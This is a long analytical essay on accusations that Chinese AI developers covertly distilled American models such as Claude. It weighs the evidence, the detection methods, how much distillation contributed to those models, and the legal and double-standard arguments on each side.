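One of Anthropic's findings is evidence against close state control. Moonshot allegedly passed Claude a request containing surveillance footage from cameras outside military facilities, from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army. DeepSeek allegedly passed on requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. If this is right, Chinese companies were sending sensitive state data to an American company without telling their customers, and officials who knew about it would have had strong reason to stop it. Officials could still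 have known more generally that Chinese developers trained on American models' answers.

### The accusers' interests

Nearly all the evidence comes from the accused companies' competitors or from the US government, a rival of China. Anthropic argued for export controls on chips in its February post. According to RANE (2026), it asked Congress in its June letter for such controls and for clearer antitrust rules so that American laboratories could share information about distillation. Anthropic therefore has a reason to make the threat look large.

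Anthropic also had a reason to play down the threat. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that competitors can learn from Claude cheaply doesn't help to sell them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how defensible Anthropic's lead over Chinese rivals was. Inventing the campaigns would also have been reckless for a company addressing both senators and potential shareholders. Exaggeration is more plausible, and it could come from choices that outsiders can't see, such as what to count as an exchange or how much traffic to assign to each company.

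OpenAI was more restrained about the newest models. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI had a commercial interest in accusing their developers, so his caution makes the company's firmer claims about DeepSeek somewhat more believable.

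### What the accused companies have said

The companies have said little. When TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusation in February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had neither answered it publicly nor replied to reporters. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June, according to Euronext. In September, Lyngaas reported that CNN had asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment. His updated story included replies from the embassy and the foreign ministry but none from the companies.

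During the peer review of its 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that text gathered from the web would have included some answers written by other AI models. The denial covers only R1 and one kind of data, and it predates Anthropic's accusations.

The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt. A company facing possible sanctions has legal reasons to say nothing, and a detailed rebuttal might mean opening its training records to competitors. Still, a flat denial has few drawbacks if it is true. As a result, Chinese ministries have made most of the public case against the accusation, although the companies hold the records.

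### Bessent's "watermarks"

American officials have also claimed to see evidence in the Chinese models themselves. On 21 July, Bessent told Fox Business that the administration was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported.

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. The developer uses a secret key to make its model favour certain words slightly, and a test with that key can detect the excess. A student model trained on enough watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes detecting this from the student's text alone, by checking whether it aligns better with the teacher's real key than with a set of decoy keys.

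The method works only if the teacher model's answers carried a watermark. Taken literally, Bessent's claim means that American developers had watermarked their models' text and that someone had used the keys to test Chinese models. He did not name a developer, a Chinese model or a test. He may have used "watermarks" loosely to mean similarities in style, or Chinese chatbots that identify themselves as Claude.

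A Chinese model introducing itself as Claude proves very little. China-US Focus printed Claude's own explanation, which was that a user's settings or prompt could be the cause. Liang and Hu give an example of the reverse, in which Claude called itself DeepSeek.

### What a model's writing reveals

Resemblances in style are better evidence when measured, and the first large test of the latest models appeared on 1 December. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 developers. They then asked five frontier models to name the model that wrote each text, without giving them a list to choose from.

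The three best judges, two Claude models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. But Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest judge, correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3.

The obvious objection is that these judges may just answer "Claude" when they don't recognise a model. They identified texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 98% of the time or more, but those from the other eight developers only 12% to 35% of the time. Desai and colleagues agree that this habit explains most of the cases where the judges attributed an open model's text to Claude. They treat K3 and GLM-5.3 as exceptions because the judges pointed to specific traits of Claude's in these models' writing, such as its dry wit, and found those traits far less often in earlier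 Kimi and GLM models. A statistical analysis of style, which didn't depend on the judges' opinions, found the same shift.

In the same study, the judges attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's US company xAI, to OpenAI's GPT. Musk had testified in court that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, so the test identified the correct source in a case where the developer has admitted distillation.

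The results for Alibaba and MiniMax fit Anthropic's account less well. Anthropic's largest figures are for Alibaba, but the judges attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT and found few or none of Claude's habits in them. The same was true of MiniMax's recent models. This doesn't refute Anthropic, because both companies allegedly targeted Claude's coding and reasoning, which may leave little trace in a short story. The models tested were also not the Qwen versions that Anthropic named. Still, if the result for Kimi counts as evidence against Moonshot, the result for Qwen should count as a failure to confirm the case against Alibaba.

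Style also can't show how a company got its data. Moonshot could have bought transcripts of Claude's answers from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or collected them from the web. But general exposure to the web is a poor explanation for a sudden change between two releases, and it would have affected all the Chinese developers' models similarly. The study makes it fairly likely that K3 and GLM-5.3 learned from Claude's writing, but it doesn't establish whether their developers queried Claude covertly.

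### How reliable the tests are

Published weights let outsiders run a more direct test. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier release from the same family. Their team is mostly from Berkeley and includes a researcher from OpenAI, one of the accusers. The idea is that a model trained on a teacher's answers finds new answers from that teacher less surprising than its predecessor did. For each possible teacher $T$ they compute

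$$f(T) = \ell_R(y_T) - \ell_S(y_T)$$

where $y_T$ is an answer written by that teacher, and $\ell$ measures how surprising the answer is, on average per token, to the earlier model $R$ and the suspect $S$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude's answers score 1.40 for the earlier model and 1.10 for the suspect, while GPT's score 1.35 and 1.25. Claude gets 0.30 and GPT gets 0.10. Claude is the likelier teacher, by a margin of 0.20.

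When the researchers knew that one of the candidates was the teacher, the method picked the right one for all 19 models they had distilled themselves and for seven publicly released models that other people had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher.

The dispute with China poses a harder problem, which is to decide whether distillation from any of the candidates happened at all. That requires a threshold for the margin, and the right threshold depends heavily on the teacher:

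| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the threshold set on other models distilled from R1 | 92.9% (26 of 28) |
| The researchers' own models, with the teacher represented when setting the threshold | 82.9% (63 of 76) |
| The researchers' own models, with a teacher left out when setting the threshold | 60.5% (46 of 76) |

With an unfamiliar teacher, the full procedure detected 13 of 19 distilled models, but it also identified the wrong teacher in 5 of 19 trials where the true one was missing from the list. At those rates, a positive result would raise a 50% suspicion to only about 72%, and that figure is rough because the samples are small.

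Hidden reasoning also makes a teacher model harder to identify. When Rawat and colleagues removed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, their success rate at identifying it as the teacher fell to zero. The test needs that reasoning, and outsiders rarely see it for American models. The researchers also tested whether DeepSeek-R1 was itself distilled, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 among the possible teachers, but they call their results on such open cases preliminary and insufficient for definite conclusions.

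Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, report better error rates from a different design. They train two sets of comparison models, one distilled from the teacher and one not, and check which set the suspect model resembles. The test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means accepting about one false accusation for every 50 undistilled models tested. But the teacher had only 7 billion parameters and the suspects 3 billion. The test also requires the teacher's reasoning, and training comparison models on the scale of Kimi K3 would be extremely expensive.

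### What would settle each allegation

An independent examiner could settle the allegation of covert querying by inspecting the American companies' account details, payments and request logs for a sample of the disputed traffic, along with matching records from the cloud companies that carried some of it. Anthropic could arrange this without publishing anything sensitive. A court could compel disclosure, but suing a company in China over conduct like this is difficult, as the explanation from Claude in China-US Focus also points out. Some claims could be checked with less evidence. For example, Anthropic says that MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious links to it. If Anthropic named the company, journalists could look for the connection in business registers.

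The companies' own records would show whether they trained on the answers. Beijing could ask for those records, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to require a developer to explain the sources of its training data. Anthropic could also make progress without them. It has Claude's full reasoning, which outsiders lack, and it could distil Claude into small test models to find the right threshold for detecting distillation. It could then give a neutral laboratory what it needs to test Kimi K3's published weights and, for comparison, models that nobody suspects. A clear positive result would be strong evidence that K3 had learned from Claude, though it wouldn't show who had collected the answers.

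Neither kind of technical evidence can settle what the Chinese government knew. That would take documents, testimony or intercepted messages showing that officials had received reports about the campaigns, funded them or directed them, and when. The American agencies may have based the word "likely" on such evidence, and if so, they could declassify part of it. Beijing can't prove that no official knew, but it could publish what its regulators have asked the named companies and what the companies replied.

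## How much of China's AI progress comes from distillation

Guo complained on 24 April that Washington was slandering the achievements of China's AI industry. The complaint is fair only if those achievements are mostly China's own, and the two governments disagree about that. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' development strategy. China's foreign ministry attributes the achievements to "self-reliance and strength in science and technology".

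Chinese companies have done original work that could not have come from distillation. Distillation has probably also helped some of them, mainly in the later stages of training, but outsiders can't tell how much. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the benefit of any given campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside".

The three agencies write that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is central. The number of requests shows that the companies wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure how much the answers improved their models. The House Homeland Security Committee makes a similar claim about China's "apparent progress", but says in the same finding that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If Chinese companies bought that data openly, they didn't get it through false accounts.

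### What a teacher's answers can pass on

A student model can learn anything that appears regularly in the teacher's text. Style is the easiest to learn, but the student can also learn how to use tools and, if the teacher's reasoning is visible, how to reason. A transcript of an AI model fixing a program includes the files it opened, the commands it ran and what it did after an error, and a student trained on many such transcripts learns to work in the same way.

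Nathan Lambert, the American researcher whom the Fudan paper cites, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters most in early fine-tuning, where it gives a model its first reasoning habits. He thinks it is especially useful when a developer enters a new field. In his example, a competitor far behind American companies on a physics benchmark could send physics problems to an American model and use the answers for a first round of training.

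A lot of work remains after that. The developer has to generate and filter more data, then run reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successful attempts. Generating these attempts uses most of the computing, and a teacher model's transcripts can't replace them. A teacher can still grade the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this, but Lambert thinks DeepSeek did too little of it to have had much effect.

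Fudan University's researchers were right that distillation doesn't transfer a model's architecture or efficiency, but it may reduce the computing power a company needs. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". He helped build Olmo 3, an American open model whose team used millions of hours of processor time to make synthetic data. A Chinese company with few chips could avoid much of that work by using an American model's answers, so Beijing's supporters are wrong if they think only architecture and engineering matter.

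### What DeepSeek designed itself

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on the day Guo spoke. Its paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the Chinese innovations in detail. Most of them deal with the computing resources needed to process long texts.

A language model stores a set of numbers for each token it processes so that it can reuse them later. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, and in the standard design the model uses all of it to generate each new token. DeepSeek's latent attention, introduced in 2024, stores a compressed version of those numbers. DeepSeek's sparse attention adds a small, fast component that scores the earlier tokens so that the model uses only the most relevant ones.

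V4 combines compression and selection. When the larger model, V4-Pro, processes a text of one million tokens, some layers merge the stored numbers for every four tokens into one entry, leaving 250,000 entries. These layers then use only the 1,024 most relevant entries, along with the 128 most recent tokens uncompressed. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all of the roughly 7,800 entries that result. DeepSeek reports that at this length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computing per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache.

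The mixture-of-experts design saves computing in a different way. Each such layer of V4-Pro has 384 small networks, called experts, and a routing rule picks six of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. The model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, about 3%.

None of this could have come from reading Claude's answers, because two models with completely different caches can write the same sentence. DeepSeek did borrow from published research, and its paper credits other researchers with the optimiser it used to train V4 and with an earlier form of the connections between the model's layers. The company has since continued this work, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a new two-part layout and a revised form of sparse attention.

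Moonshot makes the same defence of Kimi K3. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that a company representative attributed the model's improvement mainly to original architecture and denied that it was a distilled copy of existing models. This is one of the few replies from an accused company, and it leaves open whether Claude's answers were among the training data.

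Some of V4's gains also came before the stage where distilled answers matter most. DeepSeek tested the "base" models, which have been trained on a huge collection of text but not yet fine-tuned. On one test of factual knowledge, V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2 and V3.2's scored 28.3. The smaller V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests while using about a third as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and had already added some data on tool use. Still, a larger model and better pretraining are a more natural explanation for better factual recall than training on Claude's answers.

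V4's final training stage is itself distillation. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains one model to match the probabilities that more than ten of them assign to every possible next token. American companies don't give outsiders these probabilities, so this stage can't use Claude or GPT as a teacher. Any answers from American models would have been used earlier, most likely when DeepSeek fine-tuned the specialists. The paper's overview describes the data for that step only as "high-quality, domain-specific".

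The inventions better explain why DeepSeek's models are cheap than why they are good at any particular task. Chinese labs' inventions have also been limited so far. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with size) and reasoning models.

### Sixteen million exchanges in tokens

Anthropic cited 16 million exchanges in its February accusation. Whether that is a lot depends on which stage of training it is compared with.

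Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which is plausible for long coding sessions. A much lower figure is also possible, because the September advisory's phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", read literally, suggests about 1,000 each. The table compares the resulting totals with the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro and the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

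| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total for 16 million exchanges | Share of V4-Pro's pretraining data | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.05% | 0.8 times |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 0.5% | 8 times |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 1.2% | 20 times |

Even on the highest assumption, the answers would make up only about one-eightieth of a modern pretraining dataset. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so the same answers could make up most of one. Olmo 3's set is one of the larger ones. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set for training reasoning models, at about 10 billion tokens and Tülu 3, from 2024, at about 500 million.

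The totals probably overstate the amount of useful training data. In a long coding session, each request typically repeats much of the earlier conversation, so the totals count the same text many times. Developers also discard many answers.

MiniMax also accounted for most of the exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption, at most a fifth of Olmo 3's dataset. Lambert expected them to have a "negligible" effect on V4. Anthropic has since attributed over 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek, but it dates them to July, nearly three months after the V4 preview.

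In September, Anthropic published a much larger total for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be about 1.5 trillion tokens, which is 75 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and far more than a developer would normally use for fine-tuning. Either the exchanges were much shorter or, as Anthropic says, Alibaba also used Claude for a lot of other work.

### How much a student model gains

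Lambert says the number of examples is a crude measure, because a model can learn more from a few good examples than from many mediocre ones. Experiments measure the benefit of distillation more directly, but they use much smaller models than the ones in dispute.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested whether the output of commercial American models is good training data for a smaller model. The researchers fine-tuned a Meta model with 3 billion parameters on solutions written by GPT, Claude and Gemini and, for comparison, on questions paired with only the answers. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

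| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's solutions | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's solutions | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's solutions | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The effect is very large on school arithmetic. Some of it may be superficial, since a score below 1% suggests that the original model often failed to give answers in the expected form. On the harder problems, training on the American models' solutions raised scores by 1 to 5 percentage points more than training on plain questions and answers. Training on summaries of a teacher model's reasoning also helped, but less than training on the full text, so hiding the full reasoning reduces the benefit without removing it.

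A more recent paper, *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), tested tasks that take many steps, where American developers say Chinese companies have concentrated their efforts. A student model that could consult a more capable teacher model during training, and then learned from scores on its own attempts, reached 59.8 points. A version that imitated the answers it got from the teacher reached 55.4, and one that learned only from its own unaided successes reached 52.1. Copying the teacher's answers therefore accounted for less than half of the improvement over unaided learning, and the rest depended on how the researchers trained the student.

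Lambert's view fits these results. In February he wrote that he wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in what Chinese companies achieve after pretraining, though he thought it could help them catch up faster in particular areas. He added that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and that making them useful is a research problem in itself. In the later post he went further, saying distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Toner had also doubted that distillation was the main factor. Lambert's experience building open models is a reason to give his estimate weight, but it also gives him a stake in the argument, since people who build such models also rely on synthetic data and have long worried about the same terms of service.

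Lambert also disagrees with the American agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because it came out around 9 June, just over five weeks before K3's release on 16 July. That was enough time to add some of Fable's answers to a last round of fine-tuning, but hardly enough to build a model around them. If K3 did learn from Claude, as its writing style suggests, an older version is more likely to have been the main source.

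### ByteDance's reported ban

One Chinese company, ByteDance, may have tried to do without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil competitors' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow its progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relying on reporting by The Information). Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic later accused have since overtaken ByteDance's models. ByteDance is not among the companies that Anthropic or the September advisory named.

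This is what one would expect if distillation gave those companies a real advantage. ByteDance is much larger, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain why it fell behind. But it is only one company, and it may have had different priorities or made worse technical decisions. Nobody outside ByteDance knows how strictly its researchers followed the ban. The comparison is some evidence that distillation helps, but it can't show how much.

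### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between Chinese and American models limits how much distillation could have helped Chinese companies keep up. The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looks up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of AI progress.

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The same gap at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

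Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a much larger gap on tests whose questions are secret.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, with closed models, 3 December | 177 days |
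| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models with closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro's reasoning with the best closed models | 3 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Most of these figures compare open with closed models, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because China also has closed models and American companies have stronger unreleased models. Kratsios wrote that distilled models seem comparable only "on select benchmarks", so the difference between public and private tests matters for this dispute. Developers can prepare for a public test, by distillation or by other means, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them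 look a little closer than they are.

A short gap fits both governments' accounts, because a company that copied its competitor would always be a few months behind, and so would a good engineering team with fewer chips. The comparison with Amazon is more informative, since it has plenty of chips, yet its open model is about three months behind Moonshot's. Either Moonshot's engineers are very good, or American models' answers gave them help that Amazon lacked, or both.

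### Early signs as access tightens

The best test would be to cut Chinese developers off from American models' answers and see what happens to Chinese models. Something similar began in the summer of 2026, when American companies strengthened their defences against distillation.

For two months from late July, 佘 writes, Chinese developers released only small, fast models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. Some people in China concluded that Chinese models had relied on distillation to progress and that the defences had cut it off. On 23 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on another widely used index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 but ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. 佘 called it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely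 on distillation.

It refutes the extreme version of that idea, in which Chinese progress stops as soon as access does. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot didn't need distillation at all. The company could have trained the new model on any Claude answers it had saved earlier in the year, and the defences may have let some requests through.

Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's newsletter, predicts that ending distillation would be a "temporary setback" for companies that rely on it, and that independent developers would suffer most because large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. Moonshot is an independent developer, so K3.1 Pro is a better result than this prediction suggests, at least so far.

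The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, published in November, is much more pessimistic about Chinese developers' prospects. It describes Washington and American AI companies together clamping down on methods the Chinese companies have "long relied on", including access to advanced chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether tighter limits on chips or on access to American models are responsible, because both are happening at once.

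## Whether American and Chinese companies are held to the same rule

Beijing's charge of a double standard is partly right. Most of the American examples that Chinese officials and scholars cite involve some kind of permission, which the accused Chinese companies allegedly lacked. But Washington directs its policy only at foreigners, even though at least one American company has admitted distilling a competitor's closed model. American officials also call the conduct theft, though American law doesn't clearly treat it that way.

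The cases differ in what each developer used and how it got it:

| Developer | Source | What it used | How it got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models | Written answers | Published weights |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | The weights themselves | Open licence and a commercial agreement |
| Stanford (Alpaca) | An OpenAI model | Written answers | Ordinary access, under terms that forbade competing models |
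| Berkeley (Vicuna) | ChatGPT | Conversations | Users had posted them online |
| xAI | OpenAI's models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Books | Full texts | Pirate libraries |
| The accused Chinese companies | Claude, GPT and others | Written answers | Allegedly false accounts and resellers |

### Nvidia's Chinese teachers

The commerce ministry claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. It could have supported this by naming Nvidia, the American chipmaker, which also publishes language models called Nemotron and lists in its technical reports the models whose output it used to train them. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3 and two DeepSeek models to write science questions for training.

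Nvidia did much more of this in 2026. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), DeepSeek models generated about 3.7 million answers to mathematics problems, MiniMax and Qwen models generated examples of software repair, and Zhipu's GLM-5 generated conversations. The mathematics answers alone are about 25 times as many as the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, though far fewer than the 12 million it alleged for July.

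The most awkward case for Washington came in October. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia switched its main reasoning teacher to Kimi K3, the model that the White House says Moonshot built by distilling Claude. Nvidia found that the student model kept improving over several passes through K3's solutions, whereas an earlier student trained on solutions from DeepSeek V4 Pro had mostly stopped improving after one pass.

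If K3 did learn from Claude, some of what it learned has probably passed from the Chinese model to an American one made by Nvidia. Taken literally, "theft" would then make Nvidia a receiver of stolen goods, and American officials presumably don't mean that.

Nvidia did all this openly. The Chinese developers publish the weights, so Nvidia could run the models on its own machines without opening an account. Some of the licences impose conditions, though. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on an Nvidia dataset, says that anyone who releases such a model must follow requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

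The ministry's claim is therefore true of one very large American company. It is harder to tell whether it is true of "many", because developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, not by distilling it, although Fudan University's researchers cite Composer 2 as a case of distillation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 as its base, continued training the weights mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor started with the entire model, which is far more than a distiller gets.

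Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. The omission may have breached Moonshot AI's licence, which lets anyone use Kimi K2 but requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

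In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the same condition for K2.5 and asked why Cursor had not complied. Cursor probably earned enough for the condition to apply. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called their arrangement, which ran through the hosting company Fireworks AI, an "authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement may have waived the naming condition. If Moonshot, which owns the model, is satisfied, Cursor can at most be criticized for being slow to give credit.

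### Alpaca, Vicuna and xAI

The two academic cases are closer to what Washington condemns. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models, which the researchers publicly acknowledged and gave as one reason for restricting Alpaca to non-commercial use. A Berkeley-led team trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website.

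Neither team hid its method or sold a rival product, so both fit Toner's category of acceptable academic distillation. The Fudan researchers are right that Western universities did this first, but a closer comparison for Moonshot or Alibaba would be a company that distilled a competitor's closed model to build a commercial product.

xAI is such a company, as Elon Musk's testimony about OpenAI's models shows. He also told the court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", as Sokhansanj reports in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). xAI competes directly with OpenAI, and its Grok models are a commercial product.

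How xAI got the answers is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concealed its identity. Even if it did, the April memo could not have applied to xAI, because Kratsios promised to hold only foreign actors accountable. One practical reason for the difference is that OpenAI can sue xAI in an American court much more easily than it can sue a company in Beijing. The xAI case is still the best example of a double standard, and Chinese commentators would make a stronger argument by citing it instead of Composer 2.

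### Anthropic's pirated books

According to Fudan University's researchers, the authors who sued Anthropic accused it of pirating about 7 million books. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might count as fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But it let the claims about the pirated copies go ahead, and these led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

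The ruling resembles Washington's position on distillation in how it treats acquisition, because learning from a work can be lawful even when the learner obtained the work unlawfully. The legal system also applied that rule to an American company, at considerable expense to the company.

The ruling helps Beijing on consent. The authors had not agreed to AI training on their books, and the court thought that a developer with lawful copies might not need their agreement. Anthropic benefits from that reasoning, so it is badly placed to argue that nobody may learn from Claude's answers without its agreement. A court could still distinguish the two cases, because a model trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel.

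### Permission and nationality

Bessent summarised the American reply in July, when he threatened sanctions over covert distillation. He wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to IIPLA, an intellectual property association. Nvidia uses Chinese models openly, and their owners are not known to have objected. A rule against covert extraction can therefore prohibit Moonshot's alleged conduct without prohibiting Nvidia's.

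China's commerce ministry responded in September that AI models everywhere learn from one another. Distillation is indeed widely used, but that would excuse using false accounts only if permission didn't matter, and Chinese developers' own licences suggest they think it matters.

Beijing's better argument is that American companies can get permission to use Chinese models much more easily than Chinese companies can get permission to use American ones. An American company can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Anthropic won't sell Claude to Moonshot or any other customer in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A rule based on permission therefore mostly restricts Chinese companies, even though it looks neutral.

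The imbalance comes partly from Chinese companies' choice to publish their model weights, which wins them users. Anthropic chose not to publish its own. Beijing also blocks ChatGPT in China. American terms of service commonly forbid competitors, including American ones, from training on a model's answers. Chinese companies have a fair complaint about the regional ban, which is a reason to lobby against it or use other models, but it doesn't justify using false names.

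A Just Security article defends the American side more frankly, conceding that American laboratories may have broken websites' terms when they collected training data. It argues that courts can hold those laboratories responsible and that none of them used thousands of fraudulent accounts. It says the government should act to keep American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, and it expressly does not base that case on "any claim of commercial innocence" by American companies.

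Anyone who makes this argument concedes much of Beijing's point. If Washington objects to where the capabilities end up, it has a reason to treat Moonshot differently from xAI even when both companies do the same thing. Governments often treat military rivals differently, and that can be justified. But such a policy is a security policy, and officials who present it as an ordinary defence of property leave themselves open to accusations of hypocrisy.

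### Whether American law treats distillation as theft

Lee (2026), who teaches law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the developer gained access to the teacher model and what limits applied to it. American lawyers have mainly considered contract, copyright, trade secret and computer access law.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make. Hulse, Newby and colleagues write in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that unauthorised distillation would probably breach the teacher model's terms of service. Enforcing those terms is harder because a contract normally binds only the parties to it (the rule of privity), and a Chinese company that bought Claude's answers from a reseller may have no contract with Anthropic.

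In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan names privity and pre-emption as obstacles. Under pre-emption, federal copyright law can override a state-law claim that would in effect create a new kind of copyright. A ban on learning from text that nobody owns comes close to creating one, and some American legal scholars doubt that such bans are enforceable. Breaking a contract also isn't theft, and Sokhansanj warns that if every breach of terms counted as theft, the concept would have "no limiting principle".

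Copyright offers developers even less protection. American law requires a human author, so nobody owns a model's answer unless a person contributed enough to it. Copyright also covers expression but not ideas, systems or methods of operation. Courts have tolerated some reverse engineering on that principle, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to it. Copyright can protect the code behind Claude, but distillers never see it. Sokhansanj adds that the leading laboratories haven't accused anyone of infringing their patents.

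Trade-secret law is the closest fit for the word "theft". The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who acquires its valuable secret information by improper means, if the company took reasonable steps to protect it. The Act counts misrepresentation as improper but permits reverse engineering. False accounts look like misrepresentation, so the American companies have a good argument that the means were improper, but it is harder for them to identify a secret that was taken.

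Claude's ordinary answers are hard to call secret because anyone with an account can get them. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* gives the best reply, which is that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together. The owner lets customers consult that knowledge but not take it, so on this view distillation extracts "something the owner specifically chose not to release".

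*Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* is a partial precedent. A competitor had collected life insurance quotes in bulk from a website, and the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the trade-secret claim proceed because the defendant had allegedly gathered enough of the underlying database to threaten the owner's business. Millions of answers collected from an AI model might likewise capture enough of the model to threaten its developer's business. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to model answers, since it concerned a proprietary database and allegedly copied code.

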